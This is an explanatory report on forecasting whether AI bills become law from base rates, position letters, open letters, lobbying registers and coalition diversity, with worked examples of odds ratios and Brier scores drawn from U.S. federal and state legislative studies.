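# Forecasting AI legislation from coalitions, letters and lobbying records

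## What is being forecast, and from which public signals?

Forecasting AI legislation means estimating the probability that a legislature will enact a particular AI proposal. Forecasters look at who wrote to a committee, who signed a public appeal, who hired lobbyists, and what kinds of organisation took each side, because they seldom see the private conversations in which legislators decide. Political scientists have studied these signals for decades, mostly on subjects other than AI, and the growing number of AI bills now makes it possible to test how well their findings apply to AI.

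Two demands from 2025 show why forecasting legislation is harder than counting names. The more famous is the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, launched in October 2025. It calls for a prohibition on developing AI that far outperforms people at essentially all mental work, until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Prince Harry, Steve Bannon and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton all signed, according to Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). By mid-2026 the statement's page showed 71,390 signatures. Eleven months after the launch there was still no prohibition. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar were only then unveiling a bill to ban superintelligence, and it did not yet have a number, according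 to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

The quieter demand appears in U.S. Congress' *S. 2604* (2025), a bill that Senator Mike Rounds introduced on 31 July 2025. It would have required the Secretary of Defense to set up a steering committee on artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly, AI that equals human reasoning in all areas). LegiPlex's *US Federal Senate Bill SB2604* (2025) lists the bill only as introduced. But House and Senate negotiators put the committee into their compromise text of the annual defence policy bill, as DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025) describes. The defence bill became law on 18 December, twenty weeks after Rounds introduced S. 2604.

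This doesn't show that signatures hurt, because the two requests differ enormously in size and legislative vehicle. The signers of the statement want to stop something that leading AI companies have as their stated goal. Rounds wanted a panel inside the Pentagon, and he got one. According to *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws, the panel has to meet quarterly and send Congress a report by 31 January 2027. A forecaster has to allow for both differences before asking what the names add.

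### The path of a bill

After a member of Congress introduces a bill, officials of that chamber refer it to a committee with authority over the subject, which for S. 2604 was Armed Services. The committee's chair largely decides whether the bill gets a hearing. If a majority of the committee votes to send it on, the chamber's leaders can schedule a vote of all members, called a floor vote. In the Senate, most bills first need 60 of 100 votes to end debate. Both chambers must pass the same text, so they sometimes appoint negotiators, called a conference committee, to settle differences. The president signs or vetoes the result, and two-thirds of each chamber can override a veto. Bills still unfinished when the two-year Congress ends expire, and their supporters have to start over.

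Legislators often take a shortcut with AI policy, attaching a provision to a larger bill that is going to pass anyway. In a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold call the defence act one of the few "must-pass" bills in Congress each year, and count nearly two dozen AI provisions in the fiscal 2026 version.

State bills follow much the same route as federal ones, with a governor in place of the president (Nebraska has only one chamber). Most bills that fail do so early. *Can Low-Cost Advocacy Tactics Advance Legislation?* (Cohen, Struthers and colleagues, 2024) tracked 1,914 bills in the California Assembly, the state's lower chamber, between 2001 and 2020, on matters that climate change affects, such as water, energy and farming. Of these, 44% stopped in the Assembly: 41% failed in committee, 1% cleared committee but never reached the floor, and 2% lost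 their floor vote.

The exact shares may not hold for AI bills or in other states, since they come from climate bills in California, whose legislature has far more staff than most. The reason behind them probably applies more widely. Committee members vet bills heavily and tend to advance the ones they expect to pass a floor vote, so few bills fail on the floor. A bill's stage is therefore itself evidence of its chances, and a probability is hard to interpret without a date.

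Once a bill passes the legislature, the governor alone decides whether to sign it. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed a broad bill on frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. He objected that it set strict standards based on model size without enough regard for whether a system was used in a high-risk setting (Xinhua, 2026, *California enacts new AI auditing laws*). In 2025 he vetoed the "No Robo Bosses" bill. The legislature passed a different version in 2026, which bars employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or fire people (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026, *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*). Newsom signed that version, as *California Governor Gavin Newsom signs 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (Hale, 2026) reported on 1 October. In Illinois, Governor JB Pritzker signed a law in July 2026 that sets reporting rules for the largest AI models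 (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*).

### A bill, a demand, or a win by any route

The answer to a forecasting question can depend on its wording. In August 2025, a forecaster could have been asked about the Pentagon committee in two ways: "Will S. 2604 become law?" or "Will Congress order the Pentagon to set up a committee on advanced AI this year?" Both questions concern the same idea from the same sponsor, but the first resolves No and the second resolves Yes. Even the second answer could be disputed, because the committee's title lost the word "General" and became "Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee". Forecasting platforms handle this with resolution criteria, the written rules that decide whether a question resolves Yes or No. A forecaster who skips them has to guess what the question means.

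It helps to separate the bill from the policy demand, the specific thing an organisation asks government to do or not do. A demand is adopted when it becomes binding law. S. 2604 shows that this can happen without the original bill passing. A bill can also pass without some of the demands behind it. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that the tech industry lobbied against parts of the AI safety law California passed in 2025, and that safety and liability provisions dropped out. A correct forecast that the bill would pass would not have helped the supporters of those provisions. Similarly, in July 2025 the US Senate struck a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill that went on to pass.

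A group can also get some or all of what it wanted without a legislature voting. In September 2026 Newsom ordered state agencies to develop AI safety plans, reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed two years earlier, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). An advocate may count this executive action as a win, but it isn't adoption, since a later governor can withdraw an order more easily than a legislature can repeal a statute. Companies' voluntary commitments are weaker still.

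A group can "win" without having influenced the outcome. Opponents of a bill usually want the status quo, so they win whenever the bill dies in committee, even if they did nothing. Groups also decide for themselves which outcomes to count as wins. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA* lists the steering committee, which is good evidence that this advocacy group liked the provision but much weaker evidence that its work put the provision there.

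Researchers also have to choose an outcome, and often choose the one easiest to observe. Cohen and colleagues count a bill as successful once it gets through committee. A forecaster who uses their result to predict whether a governor will sign a bill also has to account for the steps after committee.

### Four signals and what they cost

A signal that takes no money or effort to send is weak evidence of how much the sender cares, so it helps to know how much of each a signal requires.

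In a position letter, an organisation tells a legislature or committee that it supports or opposes a named bill. In California, organisations can file letters through an online portal, and committee staff list the writers in the analysis they prepare for each bill. Writing a letter takes some staff time and publicly commits the organisation to its position. The climate-related bills that Cohen and colleagues studied received an average of six letters of support and two of opposition, and 28% received none. Supporters wrote about three-quarters of the letters, which fits the idea that letters are mainly a tool for people who want something changed.

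An open letter is a public statement to governments or society at large, usually signed by individuals. Most signers only have to give a name and an email address, though famous ones also stake some reputation. The organiser checks the signatures. The Future of Life Institute, for example, verifies email addresses, filters out spam and duplicates, and has a vetting team review signatures. Published totals can still differ. In mid-2026 the institute's general list of open letters showed 134,015 signatures for the superintelligence statement, nearly double the figure on the statement's own page, which included 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō. A forecaster using signature totals has to pick one counting rule and keep to it.

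Entries in a lobbying register are the expensive signal. The federal Lobbying Disclosure Act and California's Political Reform Act of 1974 require lobbyists to report their activity every quarter. The cost lies in the lobbying itself, in the salaries or fees that pay for face-to-face contact with legislators, and not every group can afford it. Charities also face legal limits on how much they may lobby, while trade associations and unions do not. In the California data, businesses and trade groups dominate the register, while citizen groups lead among letter-writers. The same split appears within industries. On a 2001–2002 bill about vineyard pests, the Napa Valley Vintners Association lobbied, while individual wineries such as Etude and Husch wrote letters.

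California lobbying filings list the bills a lobbyist worked on, but not whether the client supported or opposed them. Fewer than 1% of those climate-related bills had no lobbying, and the average bill attracted 17 instances before it left committee, so knowing only that someone lobbied is almost no help in forecasting. The useful facts are who lobbied, how much and on which side, and forecasters have to find the side in another source.

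Breadth, or coalition diversity, is how evenly the organisations behind a position are spread over different types. Researchers compute it from lists of letter-writers. Organisations with different members and interests may have to bargain their way to a shared position. Cohen and colleagues argue that legislators read a varied list of supporters as a sign that many of their constituents want the bill and that it can survive later votes. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* describes the signers of the superintelligence statement as the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety, but those signers are individuals, and the measures in the research literature count organisations.

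### Sides, coalitions and net support

In *Lobbying coalitions and their determinants*, Pritoni, Bitonti and Montalbano reviewed 80 journal articles and found three meanings of "coalition". In 59 articles a coalition required coordinated activity, in 12 it meant everyone with the same preference, and in 6 it meant a formal organisation that binds its partners. They warn that researchers cannot directly compare results across these definitions, and they found that some studies link coalitions to more success and others to less.

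A side is all the actors who want the same outcome on an issue, whether or not they work together. A coalition is the organisations that have publicly taken the same position on a bill, and it is a formal coalition when they coordinate under a name. Most public lists show which organisations took the same position, but not whether they coordinated.

Net support is the number of organisations on record for a bill minus the number on record against it. A bill with six for and two against has a net support of 4, and so does a bill with forty for and thirty-six against. The second bill is much more contested, so it helps to report both totals alongside the difference.

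For breadth, sort the organisations on one side into types and work out each type's share of the total. Square the shares and add them up. Economists use this sum, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, to measure how far a few firms dominate a market. Two measures of diversity follow from it:

Diversity = 1 − (sum of squared shares)

Effective number of types = 1 ÷ (sum of squared shares)

Cohen and colleagues give an example with ten letters of support from five types of organisation. Six come from conventional energy companies, and the other four types send one each. The shares are 0.6 and four times 0.1, and their squares add up to 0.40. Diversity is one minus this sum, or 0.60, and the effective number of types is one divided by it, or 2.5. The list is therefore as concentrated as one with two and a half equally large types. Political scientists have used the same arithmetic since 1979 to calculate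 the effective number of parties in a parliament.

| Ten letters, by type | Sum of squared shares | Diversity | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.0 |
| 6, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 2.5 |
| 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 5.0 |

Diversity is also the chance that two letters, drawn at random with the first put back before the second draw, come from different types. It can approach 1 but never reach it. Neither measure depends on the number of letters, so a hundred letters in the proportions of the middle row still have a diversity of 0.60. Cohen and colleagues wanted the number of letters to count too, so their index multiplies a logarithm of the effective number by a term that grows with the number of letters from groups that aren't heavy lobbyists. The index therefore combines breadth and volume and doesn't measure either alone. The researchers enter bills without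 any supporters as zero, since there are no shares to square.

The numbers also depend on how the types are defined. If we put the four single letters in the example into one category, such as "citizen groups", the sum of squares rises to 0.52, diversity falls to 0.48 and the effective number falls to 1.9, even though the letter writers are the same. Cohen and colleagues combined issue area with organisational form and got 44 types. A coarser scheme would make the same coalitions look less diverse.

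Grouping organizations by type can also hide disagreement. In September 2026 Newsom signed two laws on independent audits of AI systems. OpenAI supported them and the Business Software Alliance, a software trade association, opposed them, Xinhua reported. Most coding schemes would classify both as business. The date of a signal also matters, because a position published along with the outcome can't help predict it. OpenAI stated its support in a blog post on the day of the signing.

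### Odds, odds ratios and scores

Studies of bill passage mostly report their results as odds ratios, so a forecaster needs to move between odds and probabilities. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen:

Odds = p ÷ (1 − p)

p = odds ÷ (1 + odds)

A bill with a 20% chance has odds of 0.20 ÷ 0.80 = 0.25. An odds ratio is the factor by which the odds change when a predictor rises by one unit and the other variables in the model stay fixed. If a predictor has an odds ratio of 1.5, one more unit raises this bill's odds from 0.25 to 0.375, and its probability to 0.375 ÷ 1.375, or about 27%. The odds rise by 50%, but the probability rises by only about seven percentage points. The same ratio moves a bill from 50% to 60%, and one from 80% to about 86%.

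The unit of an odds ratio matters just as much. For diversity, one unit is the whole distance from a single-type coalition to a perfectly varied one, and real coalitions differ by much less. With an odds ratio of 1.5 per unit, a rise in diversity from 0.40 to 0.60 multiplies the odds by 1.5 to the power 0.2, about 1.08, which raises a 20% probability to a little over 21%. For counts of supporters, one unit is a single organisation, so even a small odds ratio can matter. At 1.02 per organisation, ten more organisations multiply the odds by 1.22.

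A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply. For example, about 13 in 100 of the bills given a 13% chance should become law. Checking calibration takes many forecasts, but the Brier score can be calculated for any number. It is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with Yes counted as 1 and No as 0, so lower scores are better. If a bill is given a 13% chance, the forecast scores (0.13 − 0)², or 0.017, if the bill fails and (0.13 − 1)², or 0.76, if it passes. A 50% forecast always scores 0.25.

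A score of 0.017 is very good, mostly because the bill failed, as bills often do. Someone who forecast 1% without knowing anything about the bill would have scored 0.0001. If thirteen of a hundred bills pass, forecasting 13% for every bill gives an average score of 0.113. A forecaster has to score below that average before anyone should credit the letters, the registers or the breadth of the coalition with having helped.

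## How often do bills pass, whoever supports them?

A forecaster should settle on a base rate, the share of comparable bills that pass, before reading any letters of support. Members of Congress introduce more than 10,000 measures in a two-year session, and Eidelman, Kornilova and Argyle (2018) report in *How Predictable is Your State?* that fewer than 5% become law. John Nay (2017), in *Predicting and Understanding Law-Making with Word Vectors and an Ensemble Model*, counted 2,513 laws among nearly 70,000 bills from 2001 to 2015, or 3.6%. The rate seems to have fallen since. The 2023–2024 Congress enacted 274 public laws, which would be under 3% even if members had introduced only 10,000 bills.

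These figures are for bills. Federal demands pass more often, because a demand can also pass inside someone else's bill, as Senator Rounds's proposal for a Pentagon committee did.

State legislatures pass a much larger share, though sources disagree on how much larger. Eidelman and colleagues put it at over 30% on average, while MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation for clients, puts it under 15% in *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025). Averaging state rates may explain part of the gap, since it gives a small legislature that passes most of its bills the same weight as New York. Neither average is much use for any one state, because states vary so much. Fewer than 15% of bills reach the floor in New Jersey and Massachusetts, compared with about 75% in Colorado and Arkansas.

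### AI bills in 2025 and 2026

*$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025), by the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), counts 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted, or 11.6%. CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, was arguing that Congress should override state AI laws, so it had a reason to stress how many there were.

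CCIA took its numbers from a list kept by the National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL), the usual reference, so checking one against the other proves little. NCSL last updated that list on 10 July, before California's governor acts on most bills. CCIA credits California with three AI laws for the year, while MultiState names nine. The Cato Institute's *States Remain AI Regulatory Leader* (2025) gives NCSL's round numbers as over 1,000 bills and about 100 measures adopted or enacted, in 38 states.

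MultiState keeps a separate list, so it is a better check. Its *2025 State of State AI Policy* gives 144 laws from 1,208 bills for the full year, or 11.9%. This supports CCIA's percentage, though both of CCIA's totals are too low. MultiState counted 99 laws from 634 bills in 2024, or 15.6%. The number of AI bills nearly doubled in a year, while the number of laws rose by less than 50%.

Another tracker gives almost twice the rate. *Debunking The Deregulators* (Winters and Weiland, 2025), a fact-check from the Consumer Federation of America, used a Vanderbilt University database with 1,065 bills active in 2025. Governors had signed 219 of them, or 21%. Differences in what counts as an AI law probably explain much of the gap. Georgia is among the leading states for new AI laws in the Vanderbilt data, but CCIA's table lists 32 bills and no laws for the state.

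The counts for 2026 are less complete. Lawmakers in 44 states and Washington, D.C. had introduced over 800 AI bills by 20 March, according to the Free State Foundation's *State Lawmakers Are Not Waiting for Washington to Regulate AI* (2026). *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), from Engine, a group that lobbies for startups, puts the session's total above 1,500. Brennen's *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026) counts 109 AI laws by 1 July, against 121 by the same date in 2025 and 159 in all of 2025. If the second half of 2026 adds the same share of the year's laws as it did in 2025, the year would end with about 143 laws, a pass rate of at most 9.5%. This estimate is rough because it divides one organisation's count of laws by another's count of bills, but it suggests that the rate fell again.

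### What belongs in the denominator

These rates vary mostly because people count different bills, starting with which states the bills come from. In CCIA's table, New York, New Jersey and Massachusetts together enacted 8 of 263 bills (3%), while Utah and North Dakota enacted 20 of 26 (77%). Excluding the three north-eastern states raises the national rate from 11.6% to 14.1%.

Forecasting 11.6% for every bill in CCIA's table gives an average Brier score of 0.102. Forecasting each state's own rate gives 0.081, about a fifth lower. This somewhat overstates the improvement, because the method uses 2025 rates to "forecast" 2025, and nearly half of the gain comes from Utah and North Dakota. Still, a forecaster can get some improvement this way without knowing who supports a bill.

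Differences between states also explain a pattern that looks partisan. In the Vanderbilt data, states that Donald Trump won in 2024 had 448 of the 1,065 AI bills and 136 of the 219 laws. About 30% of their bills passed, compared with 13% in other states. Winters and Weiland use this to rebut the idea that big Democratic states dominate AI law. But several of the legislatures in Trump-won states pass a large share of all the bills introduced, so the gap doesn't show that a Republican sponsor doubles a bill's chances.

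Duplicate bills lower the pass rate. In New York and several other states, members of each chamber often introduce the same bill, so two bills produce one law. MultiState merges the New York pairs in its list of laws but not in its list of bills. If all 131 New York bills in CCIA's table belonged to such pairs, the state's true rate would be about 7.6%, not 3.8%. Two-year sessions also lower the rate, because a bill from early 2025 that passes in 2026 counts as a failure in the 2025 figures. A forecaster asked about the whole session would have been right to say Yes.

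A tracker that counts symbolic resolutions along with ordinary bills will make passage look easier than it is. Eidelman and colleagues separated resolutions, which include memorials and proclamations, from bills. About 210,000 of 275,000 resolutions (76%) reached the floor, compared with 36% of a million bills.

Then there is what the laws do. MultiState's 144 laws for 2025 divide as follows:

- 67 deal with deepfakes, AI-made fake images, audio or video of real people.
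- 28 put specific duties on private companies that build or use AI.
- 27 contain no mandates at all, and do things like set up a study task force.
- 22 bind only public bodies.

For an organisation that wants rules for AI companies, the relevant figure is the 28 laws that impose duties on companies. MultiState doesn't report how many bills proposed such duties, so the bill counts here come from other sources. Gluck, Do and Rice (2025) sorted NCSL's list for the Future of Privacy Forum report *The State of State AI* and found 295 bills with obligations for industry, which implies a pass rate of 9.5%. *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* (2026), from the International Association of Privacy Professionals, cites an NCSL count of 589 bills on private-sector AI, which implies 4.8%. So 5% to 10% is a reasonable starting range for the chance that a bill regulating companies passes.

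Broad bills did no better. An IAPP tracker of general rules for the private sector, which Winters and Weiland cite, listed 56 bills in July 2025, of which 6 had passed. MultiState saw about a dozen bills with broad duties for companies that use AI, and no bill against algorithmic discrimination became law. Legislators also narrow some bills before passing them, and each still counts as one law. Texas, for example, passed its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act after legislators had removed many of the private-sector mandates.

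Deepfake bills almost certainly pass more often than the average AI bill. NCSL's categories for criminal use, elections and child sexual abuse material, which probably include most deepfake bills, make up only 16% of its bills, while 46% of MultiState's laws are about deepfakes. Chatbot bills pass at a rate closer to the average. Brennen counts 14 laws from more than 100 bills in the first half of 2026.

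| Which bills | Bills | Laws | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All AI bills, 2024 (MultiState) | 634 | 99 | 15.6% |
| All AI bills, 2025 (MultiState) | 1,208 | 144 | 11.9% |
| All AI bills, to July 2025 (CCIA) | 1,134 | 131 | 11.6% |
| All AI bills, to August 2025 (Winters and Weiland) | 1,065 | 219 | 20.6% |
| General private-sector rules, to July 2025 (Winters and Weiland) | 56 | 6 | 10.7% |

### How the rate changes along the way

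Eidelman and colleagues count a bill as having received floor action if it passes its first chamber or gets a recorded floor vote there. On average, 41% of state bills get that far. In Congress, 23,000 of 172,000 bills did, or 13%. Dividing the enactment rates by these figures gives a rough idea of the chance that a bill with floor action becomes law. In Congress it is at most about 37%. In the states, where the bill still has to get past the second chamber and the governor, it is between 37% and 73%, depending on whether MultiState's enactment rate of 15% or Eidelman and colleagues' 30% is nearer the truth.

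For the Future of Privacy Forum, Gluck and colleagues tracked 210 state AI bills in 2025 that would affect industry. When they published in October, governors had signed 11, and 9 more had passed both chambers in California and New York and were waiting for a signature. MultiState's lists show that six of the nine became law. Governor Newsom vetoed the other three: the "No Robo Bosses" bill, one on digital replicas and one on children's use of chatbots. Steptoe's *State AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) lists the last two as vetoed. In total, 17 of the 210 bills became law, or 8%.

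Another bill on their list, Virginia's HB 2094 on high-risk AI, passed both chambers before the governor vetoed it. With that bill included, 17 of the 21 bills that reached a governor became law (81%). In California, five of eight did. These numbers are small, and California's governor issued three of the four vetoes, so a forecaster should consider who the governor is.

The chance that a bill becomes law after passing one chamber is harder to estimate. Gluck and colleagues list 15 bills on particular uses of AI, such as hiring or health care, that had passed at least one chamber, and eight became law by the end of the year. That 53% is probably too high, because the list includes every bill that became law but only the more notable ones that stalled. However, some of the stalled bills could still pass in 2026. Even so, a bill that starts with an 8% chance and clears a chamber has improved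 its odds roughly tenfold, more than any plausible number of extra letters could.

### Predicting passage from the bill itself

Statisticians have tried to improve on base rates by using information that is public when a member introduces a bill. Yano, Smith and Wilkerson (2012) found in *Textual Predictors of Bill Survival in Congressional Committees* that adding a bill's text to information about its sponsor and committee reduced prediction error. Nay trained models on past Congresses and had them predict the next one, which is close to what a forecaster does. For bills as introduced, context such as whether the sponsor belonged to the majority party predicted enactment better than the text did. For the latest version of each bill, the text predicted better than context. Using both always worked best. Accuracy is a poor measure for such rare events, since someone who answered No to every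 bill in Nay's data would have been right 96% of the time.

Eidelman and colleagues, who worked at FiscalNote, a company that sells legislative data, did the same for the states, with a million bills and about ten sessions per state. They predicted floor action, not enactment. Because rules and habits differ so much, they built separate models for each chamber in each state. The models used:

- the sponsors' identities, parties and number, and a score for how often each had moved bills forward in the past
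- the committee, how often it passes bills on, and whether a sponsor sits on it
- the words of the bill's title and official description, which average 17 or 18 words each.

Each model was tested on bills held out from its training data. The baseline, which guessed the more common outcome in each bill's state, was right 68% of the time.

| Information at introduction | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 68% |
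| Title and description only | 73% |
| Sponsors only | 76% |
| Committee and basic facts about the bill | 81% |
| The same, plus sponsors | 85% |
| Everything | 86% |

Once the model includes a bill's committee and sponsors, adding its subject improves accuracy by only about one percentage point. This fits with how much power committee chairs have, and it means that knowing a bill is about AI is less useful for forecasting than it might seem. Adding events after introduction, such as amendments and committee votes, raised accuracy to 94%.

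They also scored the probabilities using log loss, the average of minus the natural logarithm of the probability that a model gave to what actually happened. Log loss was 0.60 for the baseline, 0.31 for the full model at introduction and 0.16 with later events. These scores correspond to a typical forecast giving the true outcome a probability of 55%, 73% and 85%. The models were well calibrated. The test was somewhat easier than real forecasting because the researchers used cross-validation, holding out each tenth of the bills in turn, rather than reserving the latest sessions for the test as Nay did.

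How well a sponsor's characteristics predict passage can vary widely by state. Having sponsors from both parties was among the five strongest sponsor-related predictors in Missouri, Virginia, Maine and Mississippi, but ranked below 200th in Minnesota and Pennsylvania. Whether a sponsor was in the majority mattered a lot in Wisconsin and very little in Texas. Brennen found that 32% of the AI laws of 2025 and 31% of those of 2026 had sponsors from both parties. Without the same figure for failed bills, we can't tell whether bipartisan AI bills are more likely to pass.

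A language model's estimate of a bill's chance of passing should be tested the same way, against the state's base rate and a simple model based on sponsor and committee. The test should use only bills decided after the language model's training data end, since the data may include the outcomes of earlier bills.

None of these three models used position letters or lobbying records. On the narrower question of whether a state bill will reach the floor, predictions from public facts at introduction are wrong for 14 in 100 bills, and predictions made once the committee has started work are wrong for 6 in 100. The error rate is higher for final passage, which also depends on a second chamber, a governor and the advantage of the status quo. The 86% accuracy at introduction may already include some of the effect of letters and lobbying. If advocates bring their bills to effective sponsors who sit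 on the right committee, some of the advocates' influence shows up in the model as the sponsor's.

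## Does lobbying on the register predict who wins?

Political scientists have studied lobbying for decades, and they mostly find that having more lobbyists or more money only weakly predicts which side wins, and that opposition predicts failure better than support predicts success. Lobbyists have to report much of their work publicly, so forecasters could add lobbying records to models that predict passage from sponsors and committees. But lobbyists in Congress don't have to report which side they are on, which makes the finding about opposition hard to apply to AI bills there.

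### What lobbyists have to report

The federal lobbying register dates from the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995. A lobbying firm has to register a client when it expects to earn more than $3,500 in a quarter from lobbying for that client. An organisation with in-house lobbyists has to register when it expects to spend more than $16,000 on lobbying in a quarter. GAO's *2025 Lobbying Disclosure* (2026), the Government Accountability Office's yearly audit of lobbyists' compliance, gives these thresholds. In their quarterly reports, lobbyists name the client, the people who lobbied, the broad issue areas, and the chambers and agencies they contacted. They also give their lobbying income or spending to the nearest $10,000.

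Anthropic's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for April to June is a typical example. It names twelve bills by number, including one on chip security and one on the effects of AI on jobs. It describes most of them only with a phrase such as "provisions related to Artificial Intelligence". The form has no box for support or opposition, so a reader can't tell which of the twelve Anthropic wants to pass. Anthropic entered the same list under two issue codes, computers and science, so anyone who counts entries instead of bills will count each bill twice.

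The money is just as hard to assign to particular bills. Anthropic spent nearly $2 million on lobbying that quarter, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026), but lobbyists report a single sum that nobody outside the company can divide. They also don't have to say which members of Congress they met. The reports come late, too. Anthropic signed this one on 20 July, so the public learned of a meeting in early April more than three months afterward.

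Lobbyists can volunteer a position in their federal reports. In one on competition policy, copied on congress.wiki as *2025 fourth_quarter Filing*, the filer reports lobbying "in support of legislation to rein in big tech". Forecasters can't rely on such statements, because filers who leave them out may be on either side. California's register has the same gap, but Colorado, Nebraska and Wisconsin record positions.

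The reports lobbyists file seem fairly accurate. GAO checked a random sample of 101 quarterly reports and estimated that lobbyists could document their income or spending for 94% of all reports. In about 2% of those, the documents differed from the report by $10,000 or more. The larger problem is work that the law doesn't cover. Bloomberg Law's *Social Media ‘Unlobbyists’ Sway Powerful But Dodge Disclosure* (2026) lists paid grassroots campaigns, public relations, polling, and strategic advice from former lawmakers as largely exempt. TurbineOne, a defence AI company, works with the lobbying firm Forbes Tate on its messaging, but Forbes Tate hasn't registered to lobby for it and doesn't have to disclose the fees, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*.

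### Ninety-eight issues in Washington

The best-known test of whether resources win in Washington is *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), by Frank Baumgartner and four colleagues. They drew organisations at random from the 1996 lobbying reports, giving more weight to those that lobbied more, and asked a lobbyist at each one to describe the issue they had worked on most recently. This gave them 98 issues from 1999 to 2002, selected regardless of whether they were famous or had a clear winner.

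The researchers interviewed more than 300 lobbyists, congressional staff and officials to work out who was involved in each issue. They sorted 2,221 participants into 214 sides. Members of Congress and agency officials counted as participants if they were actively pushing for an outcome. Most issues had two sides, one that wanted a change and one that wanted to keep the status quo. The researchers then followed each issue for four years to see which sides got what they wanted.

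Hojnacki, Marchetti and colleagues (2010), in *Advocates and Interest Representation in Policy Debates*, used these data to estimate each side's chance of success. They counted a side as successful if it got all or part of what it wanted within four years, and 51% of sides did. Their model includes whether a side was challenging the status quo, what kinds of groups it contained, who opposed it, and how its resources compared with its opponents'. The table gives some of the probabilities they calculated. In the fourth column, a resource advantage means a move from the 20th to the 80th percentile.

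| Type of side | Defending the status quo | Challenging it | Challenging, with a resource advantage | Challenging, with the executive branch opposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly business | 86% | 52% | 66% | 16% |
| Mostly citizen groups | 84% | 49% | 64% | 15% |
| Business and citizen groups mixed | 58% | 21% | 30% | 5% |

The status quo matters most. A side that defends current policy has five to six times better odds of winning than an otherwise similar side that wants to change it. Opposition from the executive branch cuts a side's odds to about a fifth of what they would otherwise be. A large resource advantage only about doubles the odds, and that estimate is uncertain (p = 0.10), so the true effect could be close to zero.

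Hojnacki and colleagues give the effect of resources as nine percentage points, but that figure is for a mixed side that starts with a 21% chance of winning. For a business side that starts at 52%, their table implies 14 points. A forecaster applying the result elsewhere should therefore use the odds ratio rather than the percentage-point figure.

Sides made up of businesses and sides made up of citizen groups did about equally well, and a side's chances didn't measurably fall when its opponents were mostly businesses. Sides that combined the two did worse than either, possibly because some members gave those issues lower priority, though the researchers had no data to test this.

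The 52% is not the chance that a bill passes, because the outcome includes partial wins, by any route, over four years, while most bills die within two. The full model also covers only 122 of the 214 sides. When the researchers measured success after two years, the kinds of groups on a side no longer predicted it, but the status quo, opposition from the administration and relative resources still did. A Congress lasts two years, so this version is closer to what someone forecasting a federal bill needs.

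The 98 issues also got less public attention than AI does now. *Who cares about the lobbying agenda?* (Kimball, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2012) reports that more than 70% never appeared in a network television news story, and only four had a television advertising campaign. The model showed no clear effect of salience, but it could easily have missed one because the sample had so few prominent issues.

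The same article describes resources as "not a very reliable predictor" of policy outcomes. Money may still affect which issues get lobbied on. Kimball and colleagues compared the issues that lobbyists worked on with the problems that the public named in surveys as most important, and found no resemblance. They concluded that inequality shows up in which issues anyone lobbies on at all. A demand with no organisation behind it could never have entered the sample of 98. The status quo may also reflect the lobbying of earlier decades, so some of its advantage may come from past spending. The selection of issues hardly matters for forecasting a pending bill, which has already got past that stage, but it matters more to an advocate choosing what to campaign for.

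### Opposition counts for more than support

The federal study needed hundreds of interviews to work out who was on which side. Researchers don't need those interviews in the three states whose registers list lobbying positions. Butler and Miller (2022), in *Does Lobbying Affect Bill Advancement?*, used the records from Colorado, Nebraska and Wisconsin and found that lobbying does predict what happens to a bill, especially lobbying against it.

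Lobbyists might win over the legislators who vote on a bill in committee, or they might affect whether the bill comes up at all. The study's data didn't support the first explanation, but lobbying did strongly predict which bills made it onto the agenda. This fits with the fact that committee chairs and chamber leaders control the schedule. Opposition is therefore probably most informative before a bill has a hearing and a floor date, when lobbyists seem to have the most effect.

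Amy McKay estimated in *Negative Lobbying and Policy Outcomes* (2012) that it took about three and a half lobbyists working for a proposal to offset one working against it.

The number of steps in the legislative process could explain much of this. If a bill has to clear five steps and has an 80% chance at each, its overall chance is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. An opponent who halves its chance at one step cuts the overall chance to 16%, while a supporter who makes one step certain raises it only to 41%. Opponents need to stop the bill at only one step, so they can pick the one where they have the most friends.

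The way organisations choose which bills to lobby on makes the state result more convincing. They have little reason to pay lobbyists to fight a bill that is going to die anyway, so they should concentrate on bills with a real chance. If they do, opposition would tend to mark the stronger bills, yet in these states it still predicts failure. For support, the same kind of choice may explain some of the apparent effect, because groups like to back bills that are already moving.

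Here too, the positions lobbyists take matter more than the volume of lobbying. Among the California climate bills, heavier lobbying was associated with failure. A forecaster who treated lobbying as a sign of support would have been wrong about both the direction and the size of the effect.

### Do business and the rich win more often?

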